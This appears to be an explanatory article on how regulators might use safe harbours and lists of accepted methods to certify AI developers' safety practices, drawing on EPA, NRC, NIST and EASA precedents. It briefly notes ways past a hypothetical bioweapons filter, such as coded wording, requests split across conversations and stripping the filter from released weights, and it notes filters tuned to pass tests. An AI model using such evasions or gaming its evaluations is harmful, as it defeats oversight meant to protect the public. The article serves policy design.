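# Safe harbours and lists of accepted methods for certifying AI developers' safety practices

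## What is a list of accepted methods, and what does a safe harbour protect?

A list of accepted methods is a regulator's published catalogue of specific ways to meet a safety requirement. A company that uses a listed method gains a legal advantage, which can range from a guarantee that it has complied to evidence that might help it in court. A safe harbour is a rule that gives a stated legal protection to anyone who meets stated conditions. Regulators and legislators already use such devices in workplace safety, mortgage lending and data security, and some lawmakers now want to use them for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The EU AI Act's version is called the presumption of conformity, and a California bill, SB 813, proposed a role for private assessors. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues,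 2024) uses the term differently, to mean protection from lawsuits and account suspensions for outside researchers who test AI models.

Frontier developers already do several kinds of safety work that a regulator might want to vet. Before release, they test a model for dangerous capabilities and ask people to attack it in search of flaws (red-teaming). They also build safeguards, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines as technical measures or processes for preventing AI systems from causing harm. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests and screening its conversations with a filter. Developers also guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who stole them could run the model and remove its safeguards. When something goes wrong, they may report the incident to governments or to one another.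 *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) counts nine practices in all, including audits of training data and labels that identify AI-generated material.

### Requirement, method and legal effect

Each entry on a list of accepted methods consists of a requirement, a method, and a legal effect. The requirement is the outcome or duty the law imposes on everyone. The method is one way to meet it. The legal effect is the advantage a developer gets from using the method, and a legislature can strengthen or weaken this advantage without changing the requirement or the method.

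The entry below is invented, figures included, but it has the parts that a real one would need.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | A developer must prevent its model from giving meaningful help to anyone who is trying to make a biological weapon. |
| Method | A filter: a second, smaller model reads every request and every draft answer, and blocks those that seek or contain such help. |
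| Performance figure | The filter blocks at least 99% of 2,000 harmful test requests that the regulator keeps secret, and wrongly blocks no more than 1% of ordinary biology questions. |
| Conditions | The model handles text conversations in English and runs only on the developer's own servers. The developer repeats the test after every change to the model or the filter. |
| Legal effect | For the legislature to choose. |

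The 99% threshold is part of the method, and the requirement itself contains no percentage. A filter that just passes the test lets through 20 of the 2,000 harmful requests, and a determined person can ask more than once. A developer can therefore satisfy the entry in full and still fail to prevent the harm that the requirement describes. The entry's legal effect determines who is responsible for that remaining harm.

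The conditions specify the models, uses and threats for which the evidence behind the method holds. For example, if a developer lets the public download the model's weights, any user can run the model without the filter, so the test result no longer applies.

British workplace law uses the same arrangement. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, approves codes of practice with the consent of a government minister. HSE says that an employer who follows the advice in a code is doing enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers. Employers may instead comply by some other means. HSE's ordinary guidance gives less assurance, because an employer who follows it will only "normally" be doing enough.

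### Between principles and rules

Without the list, a legislature could enact the requirement alone and leave developers to work out how to meet it, or it could order every developer to install the filter. Writers on AI governance call the first approach principle-based regulation and the second rule-based. Schuett and colleagues give as a sample principle that AI systems "should be safe and secure", and as a sample rule that developers must fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique in which people rate a model's answers. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier for officials to enforce, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change and suit a regulator who does not yet know what good conduct looks like, but they leave developers unsure how to comply and cost more to enforce.

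*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the economics of this choice. By "standard" Kaplow meant an open-ended norm, such as a duty to take reasonable care, which is called a principle here, and not a technical standard. Rules typically cost more to create because the lawmaker has to settle their content in advance. Principles cost more later, each time a company must interpret one before acting or a court must apply one to past conduct. Kaplow also argued that when people can cheaply find out how a rule applies to what they plan to do, their conduct is more likely to reflect it than to reflect a principle whose content a court supplies only afterwards.

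On this reasoning, a rule is worth drafting when many people rely on it often. In frontier AI, though, only a handful of companies would ever consult an entry on biological-weapons filters, and they employ scientists and lawyers who could interpret a general principle. The benefit has to come from something else, perhaps from sparing a judge or an official from having to evaluate a filter from scratch after an accident.

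An optional list falls between the two approaches. Everyone must satisfy the principle, and the list gives one certain way to do so without ruling out others. *Safe Harbors in Tax Law* (Cauble, 2014) compares safe harbours with both rules and standards, and treats legal presumptions as related hybrids. The regulator does the drafting work that Kaplow describes only for the methods it chooses to vet. A developer can lawfully use a better filter that isn't on the list, so the list avoids a common defect of rules, which is that they forbid things they should allow. The opposite error is still possible, because developers who use a listed filter that turns out to be weak stay protected until the regulator removes it from the list.

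A regulator can also move along this spectrum over time. US tax officials once had to interpret the phrase "substantial business activities", a test for companies that had moved their legal home abroad. They began with a set of factors and a safe harbour, then used factors without any explanation, and ended with a fixed rule. Schuett and colleagues recommend a roughly similar path for frontier AI, starting with mostly principles under close oversight and adding more rules as knowledge improves. Their advice assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If so, a list has some appeal even early on, because the regulator vets methods that developers have already devised. But they also assume that many safety practices are still nascent, which weakens the case for an early list because a regulator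 cannot vet a method that nobody has yet made to work.

### Who must prove what

Suppose a developer runs the listed filter, someone gets past it, and the developer ends up in court. The outcome depends heavily on the legal effect the legislature chose.

**Conclusive compliance** gives the most protection. If the developer proves that it ran the filter and met the conditions, the court must find that it satisfied the requirement. An opponent can still dispute the facts, for instance by showing that the developer skipped the test after an update, but cannot argue that the filter was not good enough. The British codes of practice work this way on the matters they cover.

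With a **rebuttable presumption**, the developer proves the same facts and the court starts from the same conclusion, but the other side may overturn it with evidence. A US mortgage rule applies both conclusive and rebuttable presumptions to a single requirement, that lenders check whether a borrower can afford to repay. Congress gave lenders a presumption of compliance for a class of loans called qualified mortgages but did not specify whether anyone could rebut it. In its final rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB 2013) made the presumption conclusive for ordinary qualified mortgages and rebuttable for "higher-priced" ones. A first mortgage is generally higher-priced if its interest rate is at least 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark for comparable loans (eCFR, the online federal code).

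A borrower with a higher-priced loan can rebut only on narrow grounds. According to the National Law Review, the borrower must show that, when the lender made the loan, the borrower's income and assets (excluding the home) would not cover the living expenses the lender knew about after the mortgage and other debts were paid. The wording of the rebuttal therefore matters nearly as much as the choice to allow one. For the filter, a narrow rebuttal might require proof that the developer knew of wording that defeats the filter, while a broad one might admit any evidence that a careful developer would have done more.

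An **affirmative defence** requires more of the developer. The claimant must first prove an ordinary case, such as negligence that caused an injury. The claim then fails if the developer proves every element of the defence. Utah's Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act is a statute of this type for data breaches, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, cites an act of that name. The ranking is not exact, because the strength of the defence depends on its elements. If the developer only has to prove that it used the listed filter, the defence is close to conclusive compliance. If it must also prove that it ran the filter *reasonably*, the court will still examine the quality of its work.

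A **reduced penalty** does not change the finding of fault. The regulator or claimant proves the violation, and the developer receives a smaller sanction if it proves that it met the conditions for leniency. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes similar protection for companies that find their own violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. These companies could receive smaller penalties or, under specified conditions, immunity, but the proposal excludes certain serious cases and cases of bad faith.

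At the bottom of the scale, use of the method is only **evidence that a court may weigh**. The claimant still has to prove carelessness, the developer points to the filter in reply, and the court gives the filter whatever weight it thinks right. This would probably be true without any statute. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes that involve AI agents, suggests that developers who adhere to an accepted industry standard could use that fact to answer a charge of recklessness. *Operational Agency* (2026), another legal paper, treats a developer's safeguards, human oversight and training constraints as concrete evidence of whether it took reasonable care. The same evidence can hurt a developer whose safeguards were brittle. To be worth having as a *legal* device, a list therefore has to offer more than this, or at least make the evidence much cheaper to produce and harder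 to dispute.

Lawyers disagree about how strong a rule's protection must be for it to count as a safe harbour. The CFPB reserves the term for the conclusive presumption, but others use it more loosely. *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor?* (Cronin, 2025) counts Texas, which in September 2025 began protecting small companies after data breaches, as the sixth state to do so, "depending on what you consider 'safe harbor' to be". The law professor Ross Davies, in C-IP2's *Professor Ross E. Davies on the "Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors"* (2020), describes safe harbours as rebuttable in practice despite their irrebuttable rhetoric, because courts and agencies read exceptions into them in light of the policies behind the law. His examples come from American labour and copyright statutes. If he is right in general, a developer should not assume that a court will treat a "conclusive" presumption as strictly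 conclusive after a catastrophe.

### Protection from whom

A regulator can fine a developer, order it to make changes or, in some legal systems, prosecute it. People who suffer harm can also sue the developer for compensation. Protection against regulatory action does not automatically cover these lawsuits, or vice versa.

The British codes concern compliance with health and safety law, and HSE explains their special status in terms of prosecutions. The American mortgage presumption applies against the borrower, a private party. In American negligence law, a company that has complied with a safety statute can usually offer that fact as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find it negligent. So if the invented entry provided only that the regulator must accept the filter, a victim's family could sue, arguing that a reasonable developer would have done more than the list required.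 A statute could instead bar the family's claim while leaving the regulator free to act. This second arrangement is much more contentious, because it takes a remedy away from people who had no part in drafting the list.

Even within private lawsuits, a safe harbour may give only partial protection, and the term alone doesn't indicate which claims or damages are covered. A legislature may cover negligence but not breach of contract, or rule out punitive damages but still allow compensation.

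A listed method may also cover only part of the legal duty. British employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and they usually show that they have done so by following established good practice. Where good practice fully meets that test, HSE (2025) relieves the company of the need, "but not the legal duty", to weigh risks and costs afresh. HSE also warns that good practice may be too narrow in scope. For example, most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. Similarly, an AI developer's filter could satisfy the list's entry for English text while the developer also sells the model in forty other languages.

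### Methods outside the list

In principle, falling outside a safe harbour does not imply that a developer has broken the law. The legal scholar Susan Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, describes a safe harbour as a rule that particular facts comply with the law, which leaves open whether other facts do. Her earlier article, *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016), describes the opposite, a "sure shipwreck", as a rule that particular facts break the law. A legislature could use both for the filter. Developers who meet the 99% figure would be safe, developers who release a dangerous model with no filter would be liable, and the general principle would govern everyone in between.

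Dalhousie University's *convergence versus bunching* (2015) reports Morse's argument that safe harbours and sure shipwrecks create different incentives. In her lobbying example, if lobbyists know that nobody will question food and drink for an official up to $10, they will tend to spend $10, "no more and no less", according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025). That includes people who would otherwise have spent $4 as well as those who would have spent $30. A sure shipwreck at $30 would give the $4 spender no reason to spend more.

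People who apply a safe harbour also tend to treat conduct outside it as forbidden, even though the safe harbour leaves that question open. More than a million US employers a year use E-Verify, a federal database that confirms a person's right to work, and they are protected from penalties if the result is wrong. Applicants missing from the database can prove eligibility in other ways, for example with a green card, yet some employers turn them away. Morse calls this collateral harm, and traces it to intermediaries who want to save money, avoid risk or protect their stronger stakeholders. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that they would not be flagged for audit over special education if they kept the share of students receiving it at or below 8.5%. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, although the agency had set no legal maximum.

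For AI the likely intermediaries are insurers and corporate customers, who could come to insist on the listed filter because they lack the expertise to check an unlisted one. The law can add to the pressure. Companies may lawfully depart from the British codes, but HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* explains that once a prosecutor proves a company did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the company at fault unless it can show that it complied in some other way. A legislature that wants developers to keep trying unlisted methods would do better to write Morse's silence into the statute, by providing that a court may infer nothing from a method's absence from the list.

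## How does a method get onto a list, and how does it come off?

The company or body that devised a method usually applies to have it listed. The applicant supplies test data, the regulator's staff review them, the public comments on a draft decision, and the regulator publishes an entry. Companies then use the method, sometimes for decades, until the regulator reviews it again or someone finds a flaw. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has kept such a list for water tests since 1973. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves safety methods once so that many power plants can cite them. The most instructive removals come from the cryptography standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that had to withdraw two methods after researchers found weaknesses in them.

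### What an entry has to state

The invented filter entry in the previous section covered how a developer qualifies on the first day, but left out most of what matters when the filter changes, ages or fails. A fuller version might look like this, again with invented figures.

| Part | Content for the filter |
|---|---|
| Requirement served | The duty on biological weapons. The entry has no bearing on chemical weapons or cyberattacks. |
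| Procedure | The same filter as before, which finishes its checks before the user sees anything. |
| Parameters | The filter's version number, the score above which it blocks a text, and the length of conversation it reads at once. |
| Performance criteria | Unchanged: the 99% and 1% thresholds. |
| Scope of validity | Unchanged: English text on the developer's own servers. |
| Known weaknesses | The blocking rate falls when users write in code or spread a request over several conversations. |
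| Monitoring duties | The developer still repeats the test after every change. It also checks a sample of real conversations each month and reports any reliable way past the filter within 72 hours. |
| Expiry date | Two years after publication, unless the regulator renews the entry. |

An entry needs both parameters, which are settings the developer controls, and performance criteria, which are results it has to achieve. If the entry listed only parameters, a developer could keep those settings long after attackers had learned to beat them. An entry with only performance criteria would protect any filter that passed, including one tuned to the test.

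EPA's *Protocol for Review and Validation of Alternate Test Procedures* (2018) is guidance for companies that want approval for a wastewater test. It sets out 17 sections for the written method, covering its purpose and limits, the equipment, the procedure, the expected performance, and the quality-control checks with their frequency. One section describes "interferences", meaning anything that can spoil a result, and ways to reduce them. EPA also wants the text to be complete enough that a laboratory never has to look up a step elsewhere. The format has no section for an expiry date, and an approved water test stays on the list until EPA removes it.

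NRC defines the scope within which a method is valid through "limitations and conditions". According to NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2022), the staff's internal instructions, a limitation describes where a method applies and a condition describes what a user must supply or do. For example, a reactor model might be approved only for a stated range of pressures, even if it could work at any pressure. A condition might require each plant to submit its own data before relying on the model.

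### EPA's list of water tests

Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works that discharges into a river needs a permit and must measure its pollutants with tests that EPA has approved. EPA lists these tests in Part 136 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Permit holders can often choose among several tests for the same pollutant, and they can make certain small changes to a listed test without asking EPA, but they generally cannot use a test that is not on the list. This list is therefore stricter than the optional ones in the previous section, and the procedure for proposing alternatives matters much more, because a better test has little lawful use until an official approves it.

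The procedure covers modified versions of an approved test and tests that apply the same measuring technique to the same pollutant. A test that uses a different technique counts as a new method, for which EPA has a separate protocol. The steps for an alternative are as follows.

1. The applicant explains why the test is worth having. It may cost less, produce less hazardous waste or suffer from fewer interferences. EPA urges applicants to discuss this with its staff before they do much development, and it drops candidates with weak justifications.
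2. The applicant submits a form, the full text of the test, and a table that compares it with the approved test section by section. It also submits a plan for a validation study, and EPA comments on the plan before the study starts.
3. The applicant runs the study. One laboratory is generally enough for limited use, while nationwide approval takes three laboratories for a single type of wastewater and nine for all types. The applicant must certify that it followed the plan, because EPA does not allow it to collect several data sets and submit the best one.
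4. EPA's Office of Water checks the description, compares the test's performance with the approved test, and audits the data.
5. If the staff recommend approval, EPA publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers the substantive ones and publishes a final rule. The test typically joins the list 30 days later.

The last step takes at least two years after the technical review, since EPA says it needs at least nine months to publish a proposal and another fifteen to finish the rule. It can take longer, as with an update that EPA proposed on 19 February 2015 and finished thirty months later, on 28 August 2017. EPA also handles methods in batches, so a method that misses one batch may have to wait for the next. EPA's *Clean Water Act Methods Update Rule 22* (2025) was the 24th proposed update since 1973, or about one every two years.

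The first of two shortcuts is provisional approval. Under the federal rule, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller as *Application for and approval of alternate test procedures for nationwide use* (2026), once EPA's national coordinator recommends a test, the agency's regional offices may approve it for limited use while the rulemaking continues. If the coordinator recommends against a test, a region may withdraw a limited approval it has already given. An AI regulator could similarly protect one developer's use of a new filter on one model while the regulator gathers evidence for a general entry on the list.

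The other shortcut applies to drinking water, where a different statute lets EPA approve an alternative test simply by publishing its decision. EPA (2025) added two methods this way and described the process as a way to give laboratories "more timely access to new measurement techniques". The process is faster because it skips the proposal stage, when outside experts could point out an error.

EPA uses the same slow rulemaking to remove methods. In January 2025 it proposed to delist tests for seven commercial mixtures of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic industrial chemicals that the US banned in 1979. There are 209 PCBs, and the seven mixtures, known as Aroclors, do not contain all of them. The mix of PCBs in the environment also changes over time. A laboratory that looks for the original mixtures can therefore miss PCBs in a sample.

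Signs of this weakness appeared in the late 1970s, when several laboratories tried out the method. Reviewers rejected about 20% of the Aroclor data for poor accuracy, and some laboratories detected no Aroclors in samples that had just been spiked with them. EPA explains that these were the best tests available at the time. It did not propose removing them until more than forty years later, after it had validated a replacement that detects the individual compounds. An imperfect water test may well be better than none, but this argument is weaker when a listed method also gives its users legal protection, because the law then rewards them for relying on a measurement that the regulator knows to be poor.

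The same proposal would also remove methods for more mundane reasons. The NELAC Institute, which accredits many US environmental laboratories, suggested dropping colour-based tests for twelve metals because it knew of no laboratory still accredited to perform them. EPA also wants to remove a test whose corporate owner no longer supports or supplies it. In May 2026, EPA's *Methods Update Rules* still presented the whole package as a proposal.

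### NRC's regulatory guides and topical reports

Regulatory guides are one of two kinds of NRC document that work like list entries. NRC staff write them to describe acceptable ways to satisfy particular regulations, sometimes by endorsing an outside body's standard. The staff publish each guide in draft, consider public comments and then issue the final version. The guides are optional, and NRC accepts other methods if they support the findings it must make before granting a permit or licence.

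Industry submits topical reports to NRC. Suppose a fuel supplier has a computer model that predicts how hot its fuel would get in an accident. The supplier can defend the model once in a topical report, and if NRC approves it, every plant that buys the fuel can rely on that approval. Without the report, each plant might have to defend the model in its own licence application.

The supplier normally meets NRC's staff three to six months before submitting the report, to discuss its scope and the likely schedule. After submission, the staff plan the work and check that the report is complete enough to review. They then write a draft safety evaluation "with holes", leaving gaps where they lack information, and turn the gaps into questions for the supplier. If the supplier cannot answer a question, NRC may stop the review or approve the method with a limitation that excludes the doubtful case.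 Such limitations are useful for AI, where evidence will often support a filter for some languages or uses and be inconclusive for others.

An independent advisory committee may examine the draft before the staff issue a final evaluation. The supplier then has 60 days to send in an approved version, marked with the suffix "-A". Once the staff verify it, plants can cite it. If a plant's application meets every limitation and condition, the NRC does not review the subject again. Suppliers normally pay the full cost of the review.

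How long this takes depends on the difficulty of the subject. NRC allows up to two years for a highly complex report, though the time can vary, and aims to finish simpler ones within a year. Minor revisions take six to twelve months. A lighter process covers changes that don't affect the safety evaluation, such as transferring a report to a new owner. These schedules assume that staff are available. Drake (2016), in *NRC Revision Initiative to the Topical Report Process (LIC-500)*, reported about 70 topical reports in process at once. He noted that NRC had historically given them low priority and had lost some reviewers to licensing backlogs and to work on the lessons of the Fukushima nuclear accident. Urgent cases easily draw reviewers away from general methods, and an AI regulator that maintained a list would have the same problem if it had few experts.

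Suppliers give NRC one version of a report with confidential commercial details and a public version with those details removed. NRC's *Topical Report Submittal Procedure* warns that staff may refuse a request to keep an entire page secret when only a few numbers on it are sensitive. An AI regulator would need a similar arrangement not only to protect commercial secrets but also because people who want to defeat a filter would read its entry closely. EPA does not face this problem with pollutants, which do not change their behaviour when it publishes the tests for them.

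Once NRC has approved a method, it reviews that method only occasionally. NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* gives a review cycle of about ten years for regulatory guides, or less if the staff think a new issue affects a guide. The owner of a topical report can submit a revision, which goes through the same procedure as the original, or ask NRC to withdraw the report if it has become obsolete. Nobody can cite a withdrawn report in a new licence application.

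### Two withdrawals in government cryptography

Water tests and reactor models mostly become outdated gradually, but a cryptographic method can fail because someone publishes a clever attack, so it is a closer comparison for an AI safeguard. NIST decides which methods US federal agencies may use to protect unclassified information, and many private companies follow its choices.

SHA-1, a federal standard since 1995, is a hash function that condenses any file into a short, 160-bit fingerprint. People who sign a document digitally are signing its fingerprint. If a forger can produce a harmless and a harmful document with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on the first will also fit the second. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that would need fewer than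 2^69, about 2,000 times less work.

That was still more work than anyone could do, so NIST had time to plan a transition. In March 2006 it told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical and to complete the move to a newer family of functions, SHA-2, by the end of 2010. It later extended the deadline for creating signatures to the end of 2013. In February 2017 researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first actual collision, between two PDF files. On 15 December 2022 NIST announced that SHA-1 should go out of use altogether by 31 December 2030.

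NIST first restricted what SHA-1 could be used for and later scheduled its removal. It took almost nine years from the first warning to end the creation of new SHA-1 signatures, and will take almost 26 to retire the function completely. The first deadline fell three years before anyone produced a collision. The longer wait for full retirement is partly justified because SHA-1 has other uses that a collision does not break, such as confirming that a message came from someone who holds a shared secret key.

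NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG in June 2006, along with three other random-number generators, which supply the unpredictable numbers that computers turn into secret keys. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, had promoted Dual_EC_DRBG.

The generator relies on two fixed, published points on an elliptic curve, called *P* and *Q*. At each step it has a secret internal state, a number *s*. It computes *sQ* and releases most of the result as output, and it computes *sP* to obtain its next state. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two researchers at Microsoft, pointed out that whoever chose the points could have chosen them so as to know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could watch the output, guess the few missing bits to recover *sQ*, and multiply by *d*:

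*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives the next state, which determines everything the generator will produce afterwards. Shumow and Ferguson argued that outsiders could not rule out that someone knew *d*, but they did not claim that anyone did.

NIST kept the Dual_EC_DRBG generator on its list. The obvious repair was for users to create their own points, which the standard allowed, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones. In September 2013 newspapers reported that NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Within days NIST strongly advised against using the generator. It removed the generator from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and from the final text in June 2015. NIST's advice came six years after the public warning of a possible back door, and the formal withdrawal came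 nearly eight years after it.

Researchers could estimate the cost of attacking SHA-1 and track its fall, which gave NIST a basis for setting deadlines. For Dual_EC_DRBG there was only a suspicion, which no test of the output could settle. However, NIST had three other approved generators, so it could have withdrawn this one in 2007 with little disruption for most users. A rule that lets a regulator delist a method only on proof of failure would have kept Dual_EC_DRBG on the list. A better rule would weigh how serious the doubt is against how hard it would be to switch to another listed method.

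The regulator also needs enough expertise to form its own view. In 2014 an outside committee that reviewed NIST's work said the agency should be able to assess NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. A regulator that depended on frontier developers to explain their own filters would be in a similar position to NIST.

### Which users keep their protection

A regulator that delists a method has to decide what happens to people who already rely on it. EPA, NRC and NIST have all been more lenient with existing uses than with new ones. If EPA completes its PCB proposal, permit holders can keep using the old tests until their permits expire. Most permits last five years or less, so the agency expects a phase-out over several years. When NRC revises a regulatory guide, plants whose licences rest on the old version do not have to adopt the new one. Under a separate rule on "backfitting", NRC must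 generally show that a change to an existing plant would bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies its cost, unless the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public. NIST stopped agencies from creating SHA-1 signatures after 2013 but still let them verify existing ones.

These arrangements make sense where switching is expensive, as it is for a power plant. A developer that runs a filter on its own servers can usually replace it much faster, so it has a weaker claim to a transition of several years. Delisting is harder on the developer if no other method is listed, because it then has only the general requirement and its own judgement to go on.

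A legislature would have to decide how delisting affects a developer's protection from lawsuits in three separate periods. A developer that met the entry's conditions before delisting has a strong case for keeping its protection for harm that occurred then, since otherwise nobody could rely on the list. It has almost no case for protection for models it releases after delisting. The transition is harder to settle, because the developer is still running a filter that everyone knows is flawed. The law could extend protection for, say, 30 days if the developer takes interim steps, such as closer monitoring or blocking a whole category of questions. An unconditional grace period would leave victims without a remedy during the weeks when attackers have most reason to try the newly published weakness.

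### Who has to report a failure

Developers who use a listed method are the most likely to discover that it has failed, but they also have the most to lose from reporting it. A developer that reports a flaw in its filter may cause the regulator to suspend the method's entry, and may lose its own protection as a result. Unless the law gives developers a reason to report flaws, they may not look hard for them.

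NRC's rule on emergency cooling, section 50.46 of Title 10, requires plant operators to report, at least once a year, errors in the accepted computer models they use. They must report a significant error within 30 days, with a schedule for redoing the analysis. An error is significant if it changes the predicted peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel by more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, so operators don't have to argue about which errors matter. A separate set of rules, Part 21, requires both suppliers and operators to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. NRC's *General Information on Topical Reports* lists Part 21 among the regulations for topical reports.

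A comparable rule for the filter could require the developer to report any technique it finds that lowers the blocking rate below, for example, 95%. The safe harbour could depend on prompt reporting, so a developer that knew about a technique and didn't report it would lose its protection from the day it found out. The regulator would then need to know which other companies use the same filter, so that it can warn them before the weakness becomes public.

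Shumow and Ferguson had no duty to report, and NIST had no duty to give them a reasoned reply. Since outsiders may be the first to notice a flaw, a statute could let anyone petition to have a method removed from the list and require the regulator to answer within a fixed time. Most petitions would probably fail, but the regulator would have to explain each refusal.

### Suspension, expiry and periodic review

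Periodic review, fixed expiry and emergency suspension can all remove a failing method from a list. They differ most in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under periodic review, the method stays on the list. This gives users stability and costs little, but an understaffed agency can postpone the review, and a cycle of about ten years, like the NRC's, would be far too long for a filter that attackers probe every day.

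If a listing has a fixed expiry date, the method drops off unless someone makes a fresh case for it, so the companies that want to keep it have a reason to gather the evidence. NIST uses expiry dates for products. Its certificates for cryptographic devices and programs last for a limited period, commonly five years, and then it moves the products to a historical list. Agencies should not buy products on that list for new systems, though they may decide to keep the ones they have. But an expiry date can also cause a sound method to lapse because the regulator has a backlog. A short automatic extension for anyone who files a complete renewal application in time would reduce that risk, provided the extension itself has a limit.

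Neither device helps if someone posts a working attack on the filter a month after the regulator has renewed its listing. The regulator then needs the power to suspend an entry at once. The statute or the original rule has to grant that power, because an agency that writes its list into regulations must ordinarily go through a full rulemaking to change it. US agencies can skip the comment stage for "good cause", but they have to justify doing so and may face a challenge in court. NIST's bulletin of September 2013 shows that an agency can warn users within days, but a warning alone does not determine whether the method keeps any legal presumption attached to it.

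A quick suspension will sometimes be a mistake, especially if a competitor or an over-eager researcher has exaggerated the flaw. The legislature can limit the damage by capping the suspension at perhaps 90 days, during which the regulator must restore the entry, narrow its scope or begin formal delisting. It can also specify that suspension ends the special protection but doesn't imply that users have broken the law. They would then have to defend the filter on its merits, as if the regulator had never listed it.

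## How close to a listed method must a developer stay?

Developers rarely implement a published method exactly as written. A company that adopts the hypothetical biological-weapons filter will probably retrain it on its own data, adjust the score above which it blocks a text, and connect it to software unique to that company. If the list protects only exact copies, any of these changes ends the protection, and a developer that finds a way to catch coded requests would have to give up either the improvement or the protection. But if the list protects anything that resembles the entry, a developer can weaken the filter and stay protected. The regulator therefore needs a rule for close matches, which are methods that differ from a listed one but count as equivalent under a stated test.

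### Procedure, performance and mechanism

A rule can require a close match to follow the same procedure, achieve the same results or work in the same way.

A same-procedure test fixes some steps and lets users vary the rest within limits. The US Department of Defense (DoD) applies one to laboratories that analyse environmental samples for it. DoD's *Identifying and Performing Modifications to Methods* (2025) treats a step as essential if the method describes it with "shall", "must" or "require", and laboratories may not change essential steps. Similarly, the filter's entry might state that the check *must* finish before the user sees an answer, but let the developer choose how much text the filter reads at once. An auditor can apply this test easily by comparing two documents. However, the drafters have to know in advance which steps matter, and if they are unsure, they will be tempted to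 write "must" everywhere.

A same-performance test compares results and ignores the procedure. *Petitions for equivalent testing or analytical methods* (2022), a US hazardous waste rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires anyone who proposes a new test to show that it is "equal to or superior to" the prescribed one in sensitivity, accuracy and precision. Under a same-performance test for AI, a filter with a completely different design from the listed one could pass if it blocked as many harmful requests and no more innocent ones. This approach gives developers the most freedom to innovate, but it covers only what the regulator measures, so a filter tuned to the test would also pass.

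Under a same-mechanism test, a developer's method is close enough to the listed one if both work for the same reason. In a memo on water tests, EPA (2007) said it had accepted modified versions as equivalent if their "underlying chemistry and determinative technique" were essentially the same as the original's. The determinative technique is the way a test identifies and measures a substance, for instance by its colour or its mass. If two tests rely on the same reaction, what chemists know about the first, including how it fails, should largely apply to the second. This inference is much weaker for AI, because two filters can share a design and a training recipe and still respond differently to the same sentence, and no one can specify how either filter works the way a chemist can write down a reaction.

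### Changes that water laboratories may make

Section 136.6 of Title 40 lets laboratories alter EPA's listed water-testing methods without a new application if the change passes both the mechanism and performance tests. The chemistry and determinative technique must stay essentially the same. The modified method must also perform equivalently, which the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations defines as producing results that "meet or exceed" the approved method's quality-control criteria. The rule is mainly meant to let laboratories deal with substances in a sample that interfere with the analysis, without the long review that a new method needs.

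Because analysts were not always sure which changes the rule allowed, EPA's *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Pollutants* (2012) added examples of permitted and prohibited modifications. One permitted change concerns Method 200.7, which measures metals by heating a sample in a plasma torch and analysing the light it gives off. The method's performance data came from instruments that view the torch from the side. Newer instruments view it along its length, which makes them more sensitive to some metals, and EPA confirmed that laboratories could use them without applying for approval. The same rule removed Method 200.7 from the list for mercury, even for laboratories that follow it exactly, because mercury can escape into the air during sample preparation.

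The rule makes an exception for what EPA calls method-defined analytes, which are quantities, such as turbidity or "oil and grease", defined only by the test that measures them. Laboratories may not modify those tests, because a different test would measure a different thing. A filter's blocking rate is likewise defined only by the set of harmful requests used and the way the answers are scored. An AI regulator could therefore let developers make some changes to the filter but none to the test.

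Even permitted changes require paperwork. The Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet's *Requirements for Using Method Modification for Wastewater Compliance Sample Analysis* requires laboratories to notify the state before they start and to compare the modified test with the approved one. The laboratory adds known amounts of the pollutant to distilled water, testing five samples at each of three concentrations, and then repeats the middle concentration in five samples of real wastewater. The results at each level must generally vary by less than 20%. The laboratory must also pass an outside proficiency test with the modified method, keep records for as long as it uses the method, and wait for the state to accept the change. This is still far less work than the multi-laboratory study that EPA requires for nationwide approval of a new alternative method.

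### Alternatives in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes close equivalents of list entries, which are optional "acceptable means of compliance" with its rules. An airline that prefers another approach can propose an alternative means of compliance to its national authority. It must submit a full description and an assessment showing that the alternative satisfies the underlying rule. The airline can use the alternative only once the authority has approved it, and the authority then informs EASA.

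The airline assesses the alternative against the legal requirement, so the alternative need not resemble the published method or repeat its flaws. But the authority has to do more of the work that the list was supposed to save. For the filter, a developer would have to show that its alternative prevents meaningful help to people making biological weapons, which is much harder than showing that it matches a percentage.

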